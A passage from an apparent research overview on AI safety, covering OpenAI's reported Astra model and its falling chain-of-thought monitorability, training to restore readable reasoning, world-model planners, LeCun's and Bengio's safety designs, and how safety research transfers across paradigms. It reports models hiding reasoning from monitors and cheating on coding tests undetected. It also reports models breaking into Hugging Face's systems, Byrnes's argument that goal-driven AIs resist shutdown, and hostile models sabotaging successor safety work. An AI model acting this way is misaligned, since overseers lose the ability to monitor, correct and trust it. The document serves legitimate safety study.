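OpenAI also measured *controllability*, which is how often a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should contain. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The reassuring finding from March had held for six months. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to mislead anyone, but overseers can no longer assume that it is unable to do so.

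OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that Astra is nevertheless safer than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good alignment comes from reading its chain of thought and is now worth less. This objection doesn't apply to tests based only on what the model does.

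### What OpenAI has confirmed about the architecture

The report of recurrent depth came from an anonymous source. Pachocki replied on the day it appeared that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to his post. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes The Information's account. The company told her that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

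Two months after the release, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) still described the looped architecture as reported by the media but "not categorically confirmed" by OpenAI. OpenAI has confirmed that monitorability fell and has given a rough limit on depth, but it hasn't said publicly which layers repeat, if any, or how many times. Pachocki promised more details about the architecture.

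Pachocki's factor of two is useful, but it doesn't settle whether Astra loops its layers. In the table, running the middle layers twice makes the model 1.6 times as deep, so his figure would allow a modest loop, but a developer could also add that depth by stacking more layers. The figure also compares Astra with GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI has never published. A comparison with Sol would be more informative. If Pachocki is right, though, Astra is far from being able to reason at length without writing its reasoning out, and people who said it "uses neuralese" were wrong.

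### Why monitorability fell

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline, and architecture isn't one of them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at thinking about their own reasoning. And better pre-training makes them more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Korbak, who likewise attributes the drop to "a jump in intelligence" and not to architecture or direct training on the reasoning.

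OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, tested how several factors affect controllability and how well models perform without a chain of thought. Wang's team, which included Korbak before he left the company, found that models perform better without a chain of thought as the base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a perplexity of 10 is like choosing between ten equally likely words. Some architectural changes also improved this performance. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability. Wang's team consider both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent.

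A lab that avoided loops to keep reasoning readable would still lose some monitorability as it trained its ordinary transformers better, because the purpose of pre-training is to reduce perplexity, and lower perplexity correlates strongly with lower monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this correlation.

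Other labs' reports partly support this. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. But Google DeepMind found no increase in controllability over an earlier Gemini model after adjusting for the length of the reasoning, and Anthropic reported only a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1. The huge rise in controllability between Sol and Astra therefore doesn't seem to result automatically from greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that Claude models already had much more control than OpenAI's, so Astra may have caught up with them because of its training data.

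The same commentary argues that unwritten reasoning improved too quickly for general progress to explain. AISI had tested how difficult a maths problem Astra could solve without written working, measuring difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. The commentary's estimate, based on Astra's overall ability, was five to nine minutes, but the result in the system card was about 30. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

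AISI returned to the subject in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). By then its estimate for Astra was about 40 minutes, compared with at most six for the models it had tested before, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

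To measure how much architecture contributed, labs could train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how well they reason without a chain of thought at equal perplexity. A cheaper approach builds on draganover's proposal that every frontier lab publish its models' perplexities alongside their results without a chain of thought. If ordinary transformers fall along one line when those results are plotted against perplexity, and Astra sits well above it, something besides better pre-training helped Astra. Contaminated test data could still be the cause, but loops would become a more likely explanation.

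### What the labs now publish

Davies and Bearman checked whether labs had done what Korbak and colleagues asked. They scored 21 things a developer could disclose on qualities such as how informative they would be and how easily an outsider could verify them. They then chose one indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. When they compared these indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, all three companies received the same ratings.

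| Indicator | What it shows | Disclosure by each company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details | Whether the model still needs to write | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether people can read the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the actual computation | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions | Full |

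Davies and Bearman summarise this by saying that each indicator has been reported by at least one developer, but no developer has reported them all. That is slightly generous, since uplift is the only indicator on which any developer got full marks. The companies also use different tests, so an outsider can't tell whose model is easiest to monitor. The ratings are rough too, because two people assigned the scores used to choose the indicators, and the middle of their scale has no fixed definition.

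Still, disclosure has grown quickly. Davies and Bearman found that the first routine model release to include uplift was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and by October all three companies were reporting it. Europe has made part of the 2025 request more formal. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting on monitorability becomes a filing to the European AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

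Architecture is the hardest information to get companies to share. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about architecture when it is highly relevant to risk, but it worries about leaks. OpenAI released Astra without a public record of its architectural choice. Such a record is the only disclosure the 2025 paper suggested specifically for new designs.

### Training models to reason more readably

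If most of the loss comes from training, developers may be able to train some of it back. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that helps to predict its answer. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. For each attempt, the software calculates how likely the answer is after the model's own reasoning, and how likely it would be, on average, after the reasoning from each attempt in the group. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward is

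log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability).

Suppose there are four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), about 0.83. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. A model could cheat by inventing a code that only it can decode. To discourage this, Anwar's team also penalise changes during training to which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning.

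The researchers also tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. They first trained an open model with about 120 billion parameters to keep its reasoning short. Its average monitorability on difficult science questions, as scored by another model from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. A second, smaller model had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it. After training with the method, a monitor caught 37% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest cases.

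The abstract describes recovery of "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but those average figures for the first experiment show a smaller recovery. The result is still encouraging, and it challenges OpenAI's rule that developers should leave the reasoning alone. But Anwar's team worked with ordinary transformers, and their method encourages a model to write down what is relevant without making writing necessary. A deeply looped model might produce helpful explanations throughout its training and still be able to work without them.

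The method also has a practical advantage over a campaign about architecture because developers apply it after pre-training. A lab could therefore adopt it late, as with inoculation prompting.

### What did the campaign achieve?

Many critics think Astra shows that OpenAI failed to restrain itself under competition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about loops was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the step "potentially reckless". Rob Wiblin accused OpenAI of destroying the only meaningful safety assurance anyone had in order to stay competitive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, considered the loss of insight into models' reasoning a bigger deal than the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

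Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it sets. If the leading lab uses a few loops, others may copy it and add more, until unreadable reasoning becomes the default. This could happen even if OpenAI's own use is harmless. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that the critics' alarm carries a related risk, because competitors who wrongly conclude that OpenAI has already abandoned readable reasoning have less reason to preserve their own.

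Pachocki answered that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that preserving it is a core goal of its research. He expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed the 2025 paper, was not satisfied and replied that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

The competition argument doesn't depend on loops. Davies and Bearman note that labs may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability unless they know their rivals will too, and that bad publicity did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. But the 2025 paper recommended only that developers weigh a loss of monitorability against other considerations, not that they withhold the model. OpenAI can say that it did so and judged the better-aligned model to be safer overall. This flexibility made the paper easy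 for people at rival companies to sign, but it also meant that the paper placed few limits on what any of them did next.

The case that the campaign made the decline visible is stronger. OpenAI published the bad result on the day of release, with comparisons that let critics quote exact numbers against it. The same document included findings from AISI's tests of the model before release. Without those tests, outsiders might have noticed only that Astra's reasoning was shorter. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since OpenAI had been studying its models' reasoning before July 2025 and several of the people responsible for that work also signed the paper. The spread of similar measurements to all three labs is harder to explain without some shared pressure, although the labs also had their own safety reasons for making them.

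Defending readable reasoning can be worthwhile even if, as a more pessimistic view holds, it was always going to disappear as models improved. The link with perplexity supports that prediction, and *Astra is hard to monitor* says it is very likely that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring won't be able to do the job OpenAI currently relies on it for. But a temporary safeguard can still be useful. Wildeford pointed out that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what happened in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the attack if it had been running. The 2025 paper called the opportunity "fragile" in its title, so its authors weren't relying on it to last.

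Judging by the public record, the campaign therefore influenced what labs measure and publish more than what they release. That is an achievement, but a smaller one than keeping the reasoning of new models readable.

### Could earlier work on latent reasoning have changed the outcome?

Safety researchers noticed latent reasoning while there was still time to act on it. The relevant designs were public by early 2025, the position paper named them within months, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a way to measure depth six months before Astra's release. Few attempts at early entry will have better access than the field had to OpenAI, where Korbak worked for much of the period and the chief scientist had signed the position paper.

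That access may even have worked. OpenAI's researchers told reporters that the company limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. If so, someone inside persuaded the company to set a limit, though nobody outside knows what depth it would have chosen otherwise. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing its design as restrained, so its statement is weak evidence until someone independent has seen the architecture.

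How much even earlier work would have helped depends on the cause of the decline, which is disputed. If OpenAI is right that architecture contributed little, a researcher who spent 2024 and 2025 on a looped-model team could not have prevented most of the decline. She would have done more good by developing training methods like Anwar's, or ways to monitor a model that don't rely on its text. If loops explain much of the unexpected jump in unwritten reasoning, she might have made a difference by showing early on how much each extra pass reduces monitorability. Labs could then have considered that loss when choosing how many passes to use.

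Even so, she would probably have needed to work at a frontier lab. Geiping's team released its model openly, so anyone could have used it to develop better logging or safety tests for loops. But there is no public sign that OpenAI took its monitoring practices from an academic project like this one.

Action after Astra may also matter. A week after the release, Greenblatt and two colleagues proposed that developers report their models' opaque serial depth, with outside verification, and publish a policy on which architectures could damage monitorability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both signed the 2025 paper, have since argued for preserving transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation. They would also require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. These proposals are much more specific than the original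 request, partly because people had a concrete case to discuss after Astra's release.

Efforts to keep reasoning readable may not be too late, because labs choose an architecture again for each new pre-training run, and no frontier developer has confirmed using a model that can reason at length without writing. If Pachocki's figure is correct, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would require little change from OpenAI today. Complying would be much harder for a company that had already built its chips, software and prices around models that loop 16 times.

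## What could safety researchers shape in world models?

OpenAI had already trained Astra when outsiders began to argue about its architecture. World models are at an earlier stage. In May 2026, researchers on Google's Genie project compared them with the language models of 2021, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*, an investor's newsletter, reports that the start-up Odyssey places them in "the GPT-2 era", which is earlier still. If these comparisons are right, many conventions should still be open. But people use the term "world model" for systems that have little in common, and a safety researcher would find different things to change in each.

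### Four kinds of world model

*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea of world models to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their minds and use it to try out actions before taking them. According to Fortune (2026), many current AI versions go back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Yann LeCun's version, the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), predicts abstract features of a scene. LeCun (2026) describes it in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor calculates how a proposed action will change them. The predictor doesn't generate the resulting image, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Training brings the prediction closer to the encoder's numbers for what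 really happened. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same numbers, a failure known as collapse, so developers also train it to keep its features informative. To act, the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome scores well on its objective.

Google's Genie models generate interactive video. The user describes a scene or supplies an image, then moves around in the scene or changes it with further instructions, while the model produces each new frame. Google launched Genie 4 in October 2026. It simulates collisions and flowing water, and adds sound. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around one minute of continuous interaction.

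In the Dreamer line of work, an agent practises inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without interacting with the game during training. The researchers first trained a model to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained it to imitate the players and to predict when a player would complete a task, such as mining iron. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions, with rewards based on predicted task completion. In 1,000 hour-long tests in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings.

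A fourth kind of world model is meant to support proofs about how an AI system will behave. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others propose combining a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces either a proof that the system will cause only those effects or an upper limit on the probability that it will cause others. People have to be able to inspect the model, so its builders would ideally write it as equations or code. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach whose intended uses include balancing a power grid.

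### Do any of them rival language models?

World models are still limited. Genie 4's worlds last a minute or two, and Dreamer 4 rarely finds a diamond in Minecraft, a task that takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes. LeCun says in his lecture that today's AI can write code and win mathematics Olympiads but still can't clear a dinner table.

LeCun nevertheless advises researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the 90 trillion bytes of text that a typical language model trains on. That shows how much information text leaves out, but counting bytes overstates the difference, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. LeCun also says that agents based on language models cannot imagine the effects of their actions. That is hard to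 reconcile with reasoning models, which often work through an action's consequences in writing before taking it, though his case is stronger for robots.

Google treats world models as an addition to language models. It calls simulated worlds a key stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence, but Genie 4 depends on Gemini, Google's language model, to plan complicated events. Dreamer 4 is also closer to the current paradigm than it looks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares the model's training to that of language models, since both start with a large transformer trained on varied data and then use reinforcement learning on generated experience. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is sceptical of the whole category. 蒋 reports that she thinks the term has come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal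 model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has few results of its own. Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report. Even one company that supplies data to world-model developers knows little about how they will use it. Danijar Hafner, who invented Dreamer, has left Google DeepMind to run the robotics company Embo.

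Little safety work has been done on these systems. On its website, AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among its four aims and promises open publications, but doesn't mention a safety team. Google DeepMind has a large safety group, but the safety testing it describes for Genie 4 concerns harmful content, such as what a user might ask the model to show. Princeton's IROM Lab, which works with Google DeepMind and Nvidia, studies problems closer to those of an agent that relies on a world model. Its open research questions include how to measure a model's uncertainty and how to train a model to judge whether an action is safe, which the lab notes requires examples of "the very failures we hope never happen".

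### Two ways a planner can go wrong

Suppose a robot cart has to deliver medicine in a hospital. Its world model predicts the outcome of each route, and its planner chooses the route with the lowest cost:

cost = seconds taken + 1,000 × chance of hitting someone.

The ward floor is wet, which makes it harder for the cart to stop.

| Route | Seconds | True chance of hitting someone | Cost, correct prediction | Cost, model assumes dry floor | Cost, oxygen tube included |
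|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast through the ward | 20 | 5% | 70 | 25 | 220 |
| Slow through the ward | 35 | 1% | 45 | 37 | 195 |
| Detour | 50 | 0.1% | 51 | 51 | 51 |

With correct predictions, the cart goes slowly through the ward. But if the model learned only from dry floors, it might predict a 0.5% chance of a collision on the fast route and 0.2% on the slow one. The fast route then has the lowest predicted cost, so the cart speeds through the ward with an actual 5% chance of hitting someone. The cost function is fine, and the harm comes from a wrong prediction about friction.

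The cost function can also be wrong. Suppose a patient's oxygen tube lies across the ward floor, and the cart has a 30% chance of pulling it loose on either ward route. The model predicts this correctly, but whoever wrote the cost function didn't think of tubes, so the planner still picks the slow route. If the cost function treated a loose tube as equal to 500 seconds of delay, the planner would take the detour. Better predictions can't fix this error, because the cost function has no penalty for pulling the tube loose.

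The more plans a planner considers, the more likely it is to choose one because the model is wrong about it, so searching harder makes prediction errors more dangerous. If 1,000 plans all have a true score of 50, where lower is better, and the model's predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5, the plan that looks best will have a predicted score of about 34. With only ten plans, it would be about 42.

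*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied this problem in released world models that predict abstract features. The planners it tested generate many action sequences, favour those with the best predicted scores and search again near them. Sometimes a planner found a plan that would have worked, kept searching and finished with one that failed. The world models could not distinguish the bad plans from good ones, and limiting the size of the actions removed only some of the bad plans.

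*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent has a large enough range of behaviours to choose from. A world model is exploitable, in the paper's sense, if one behaviour ranks above another in the model but below it in the real environment. The paper also defines a weaker kind of exploitation and calculates a "safe horizon", a number of steps over which a planner can avoid it.

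### What developers have not yet settled

One open choice is whether planners treat safety as a cost or a limit. LeCun's diagrams show "guardrail costs" alongside the cost of the task. If a planner adds them together, enough urgency can outweigh safety. In the hospital example, a manager who wanted faster deliveries might make each second count four times as much. The fast route would then cost 130, the slow one 150 and the detour 201, so the cart would take the fast route and accept a 5% chance of hitting someone. A fixed limit of 1% would rule that route out however much time counted, provided the prediction was correct. Safety Gym separated reward and safety in a similar way in 2019, but Gym's successor never adopted the separation. World-model planners don't yet have a dominant interface, so a researcher could still try to build a separate safety limit into one.

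Someone also has to decide who writes the objective. Hafner and colleagues took Dreamer 4's rewards from labels already attached to the recordings, which mark events such as obtaining an item. These labels were convenient but cover only what the game recorded. A factory that buys a planner might have its own engineers write the objective, and they would need a way to test it for omissions like the oxygen tube.

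World models also differ in whether people can see what they predict. A Genie model's predictions are video, which anyone can watch. Dreamer 4 predicts compressed features, but its developers can turn these back into pictures, and did so to inspect the agent's imagined practice. A JEPA doesn't need to produce pictures. Its developers could train a separate decoder for inspection and save the predictions behind every plan, but this would cost money without improving the plans. The choice resembles the one between written and latent reasoning, except that a JEPA's reasoning starts out unreadable. A decoder might also produce a convincing picture that omits whatever the features omit, and methods for reading language models may not work here.

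There is no standard way to report prediction errors either. Google DeepMind says objects in Genie 4 can drift or change and the model has difficulty simulating several interacting agents, but the announcement gives no error rates. A benchmark could report how often planners abandon a working plan for a bad one, as *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* does, or how many steps ahead a model stays reliable. Outsiders can run such a benchmark on any model whose weights are public, but for Genie 4 they have to work with the access Google sells.

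A fifth choice is whether a world model has information about the agent's goal, which matters most if companies use world models as training environments. Google wants agents to learn new skills inside Genie, whereas LeCun's lecture lists "world simulators" among the things that world models should not be. An agent trained in a simulator can learn to exploit its mistakes, and the risk is greater if the simulator has information about the agent's goal. Hafner's team designed Dreamer 4 so that the task can affect predictions only through the agent's actions. They also avoided training its predictions of events mainly on successful play, which would have made the model too optimistic. Jackson (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* that Genie 3 likewise had no information about an agent's goal.

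In Genie 4's robotics demonstration, Gemini writes a plan for the robot and passes each step to Genie as a caption while Genie generates the scene. A simulator that follows captions might show the robot succeeding because the caption describes success, even if a real robot would drop the object. Google presents this as an early experiment and may not train robots this way. A simple test would be to give the simulator a caption that contradicts the robot's movements and see which one the video follows. If safety researchers got that test into the standard evaluation now, they could prevent a good deal of training on misleading simulations later.

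### Is LeCun's design safe by construction?

LeCun proposes making AI safe by building the objective into the system. In a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) called for AI that is safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". According to VentureBeat, he has since said of JEPA-based systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish" the goals people give them.

One advantage of this design is that the hospital cart's cost function is a separate component that someone can read and edit, and a new limit applies the next time the cart makes a plan. A language model's aims are spread through its weights, so developers can change them only indirectly, by training. LeCun also wants guardrails at every level of a plan. In his example, a system planning a trip from his New York office to Paris first plans to get to the airport, then works out how to leave the building and find a taxi, and each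 level could have its own safety constraints.

But a system that can only pursue its objective is safe only if the objective is right. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience-inspired AI researcher, made this argument in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), which discusses the 2022 paper where LeCun set out the architecture. LeCun's paper describes an "intrinsic cost", a fixed module that measures the agent's discomfort and so determines its ultimate goals. The module could include pain, hunger, curiosity, pleasure in human company and distress at human pain. Byrnes points out that LeCun never explains how to write it.

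Byrnes argues that several of the listed drives would make an AI harder to control. An AI that wants to avoid hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

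He then tries to work out how a developer might build in kindness. People could score each frame of video from the robot's cameras for things like whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A network trained on those scores would become part of the intrinsic cost. But the AI could get an excellent score by keeping people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, as long as they kept thanking it. Or it might discover that films with certain odd visual textures score better than any real event, and watch them indefinitely. The scoring network would face situations unlike its training examples, and the planner would search for exactly those in which the network is wrong. The same problem applies to the *critic*, a second network that estimates future costs. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour couldn't drift, but this would also preserve any mistake in it.

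Byrnes had to guess at the details, and some of what he criticized may have changed. LeCun's 2026 lecture includes task costs and guardrail costs, but not hunger or curiosity. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposed changes to the architecture that might address Byrnes's objections. But LeCun's lecture doesn't explain how to write a guardrail for anything as broad as human welfare, so Byrnes's main point still holds. The findings on planners that exploit released world models also support his view that search will find the errors in a learned component, although they concern prediction errors in small systems rather than a robot's motives.

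Another difficulty is that a JEPA's encoder learns to discard details that are hard to predict. Some of those details matter, such as a child's movements in a crowded corridor or the position of a loose tube. A guardrail written later cannot take discarded details into account, because it can only penalise what the encoder represents.

The case for LeCun's approach is strongest in the industries AMI Labs wants to enter first, such as industrial process control. Engineers can list most of the ways a boiler can fail, and they already have sensors for pressure and temperature. Joining AMI to write and test guardrails for such systems would be ordinary, useful engineering, but it would not show that anyone could write equivalent guardrails for an AI that runs a company.

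### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to remove the objective altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but doesn't try to change it. It would have a world model that produces possible theories to explain the data, and a second component that answers questions by averaging over those theories:

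chance of an outcome = sum of (probability of each theory × chance of the outcome under that theory).

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with about $30 million from donors.

Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent that someone else has built. In the hospital example, it might give an 80% probability to the theory that the floor is dry and 20% to the theory that it is wet. If the agent takes the fast route, its chance of hitting someone is 0.5% on a dry floor and 5% on a wet one, so the weighted average is 1.4%. A 1% limit would therefore block the fast route, although the most probable theory alone would have allowed it. Averaging protects against some prediction errors, provided that at least one of the theories includes the danger.

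It doesn't define what counts as harm. Somebody still has to ask about the oxygen tube or train the system to recognise harm in general, which brings back the problem Byrnes raised. Nobody can list every theory of a complicated world, either, so the system would have to approximate the average with a neural network. The network may be overconfident in the unusual situations where its uncertainty matters most.

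Critics also doubt that a powerful predictor would remain free of goals in practice. A short program could repeatedly ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve something, carry out that action and report the result. Together, the program and the predictor would be an agent. Predictions can also change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. A system that learned to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts would be influencing the world. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, but the answer may be wrong once people see it.

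Competition may also push companies toward agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents are more useful than passive tools and also better at learning, because they can choose what to observe and which calculations to run. The labs' enthusiasm for training agents since then suggests that he was right about demand. This is a strong objection to replacing agents with Scientist AI, but a weaker one to using it as a guardrail, since a company could keep its agent and pay to have Scientist AI check risky actions.

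Guaranteed Safe AI is also promising but difficult. A proof that the cart will stay below a 1% chance of collision doesn't hold if it assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet. Safeguarded AI's plans therefore included monitors that compare the model with reality, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two differ. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that models of the physical world and measurements of its current state aren't good enough to prove the strongest claims people want, such as that an AI will never help cause a pandemic. Proofs about a power grid are much more plausible, because engineers already have good equations for it and can measure most of what matters.

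### Joining a company or building an alternative

AMI Labs and Google DeepMind are developing products, so a default that a researcher changes there could reach customers. Safeguarded AI and LawZero are separate efforts that put safety first. Their researchers have much more freedom to choose the defaults, but they can be less sure that a company will use the results. MIRI had the same freedom when it looked for an alternative to deep learning, and its work had little effect on how companies build AI.

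LawZero and Safeguarded AI can avoid this problem in a way MIRI could not, because a guardrail or verifier can work with someone else's agent. A hospital could check its cart's plans without waiting for other hospitals to do the same, much as a server can check its callers under MCP. Because the check would add cost and delay and sometimes block good plans, its developers would have to show that it prevents enough accidents to be worth using.

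Inside a company, much of the obvious safety work is also capability work. A planner will complete more tasks if it stops choosing plans that only look good, so AMI and Google have reason to fix that problem themselves. A safety researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on things customers don't immediately notice, such as a decoder for inspecting predictions, a published error rate or a limit that holds even when a task is urgent.

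Some of these defaults are also harder to change later than others. In LeCun's design, developers can change a guardrail after training, so arriving late would matter little. The encoder's representations are much harder to change, because retraining the encoder could alter the features that every predictor and cost function depends on. A researcher who joined a JEPA team early should therefore probably spend less time writing guardrails than testing whether the encoder still represents the people, tubes and other fragile things that a guardrail would need to protect.

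## How much research on current models would carry over to a different kind of AI?

A JEPA doesn't produce written reasoning, so a researcher who had spent two years improving chain-of-thought monitors would have little to offer LeCun's company. One who had spent that time designing tests for sabotage might only need to connect them to the new system. If the paradigm changes, the value of deepening research on current models depends on which kind of researcher is more typical of the field.

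### What each method assumes

Safety methods differ in how much they assume about the AI they are for.

| The research depends on | Examples | What a new kind of AI must have |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | Tests for dangerous abilities, monitors that watch actions | Inputs and outputs that the test can handle |
| Learned internal representations | Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders | A trained network whose internal values people can record |
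| A training method | Honesty training, deliberately misaligned test models | Training by examples or rewards |
| One feature of a design | Reading the chain of thought | The same feature |

Methods in the first row should carry over most easily. Some work on *AI control*, which tries to limit the damage even a badly intentioned system can do, assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. But behavioural tests still depend on what kinds of input and output a system has. An interview about an AI's values works on any system that converses in English, whatever its architecture, but not on a hospital cart that only plans routes.

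There are two reasons to expect the second row to carry over as well. A general AI needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task, so a method that looks for the few parts active at a time should work on many designs. Different networks that learn about the same world may also develop similar representations, though that is still a hypothesis.

The rows don't match the usual names of research fields. For example, a study of how particular attention heads cooperate belongs in the last row, although most people would call it interpretability. A method in that row can also fail without a change of paradigm, as people who read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning discovered.

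### Repeating the research, or getting help from today's models

*Direct transfer* means applying an existing method to the new system. The old measurements are no longer useful, but the idea behind the method still is. If a method took two years to invent and takes two months to adapt, about eleven-twelfths of the work carries over, and AI coding assistants keep reducing the work of adapting it. Good research questions can also carry over when their first answers don't, as reward hacking did when the field moved from game-playing agents to language models.

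Findings about current models might not transfer directly, mainly because a new kind of AI might generalise differently. A questionnaire that identifies language models that flatter users might not predict how another system treats its users. A test model that researchers have deliberately misaligned might also differ from one that becomes misaligned on its own, and the difference could be larger in an unfamiliar architecture.

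Findings about current models can be fragile even among similar models. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect, and also the earlier result that a little good training seemed to reverse it quickly. Most of the rapid reversal disappeared once they controlled for response length. An internal change that earlier researchers had taken as a signature of misalignment also didn't consistently track behaviour. Anyone who repeats such an experiment on a new architecture will need to repeat the controls too, so adapting it will take longer than running old code on a new model.

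*Indirect transfer* doesn't require the two systems to be similar, because today's language models will probably help to build whatever replaces them. A secretly hostile model could sabotage safety work on its successor or steer the successor towards its own goals, while a trustworthy one could monitor the successor's actions. Besides not being hostile, a model would have to try hard on problems where its answers are difficult to check, and report when it has failed.

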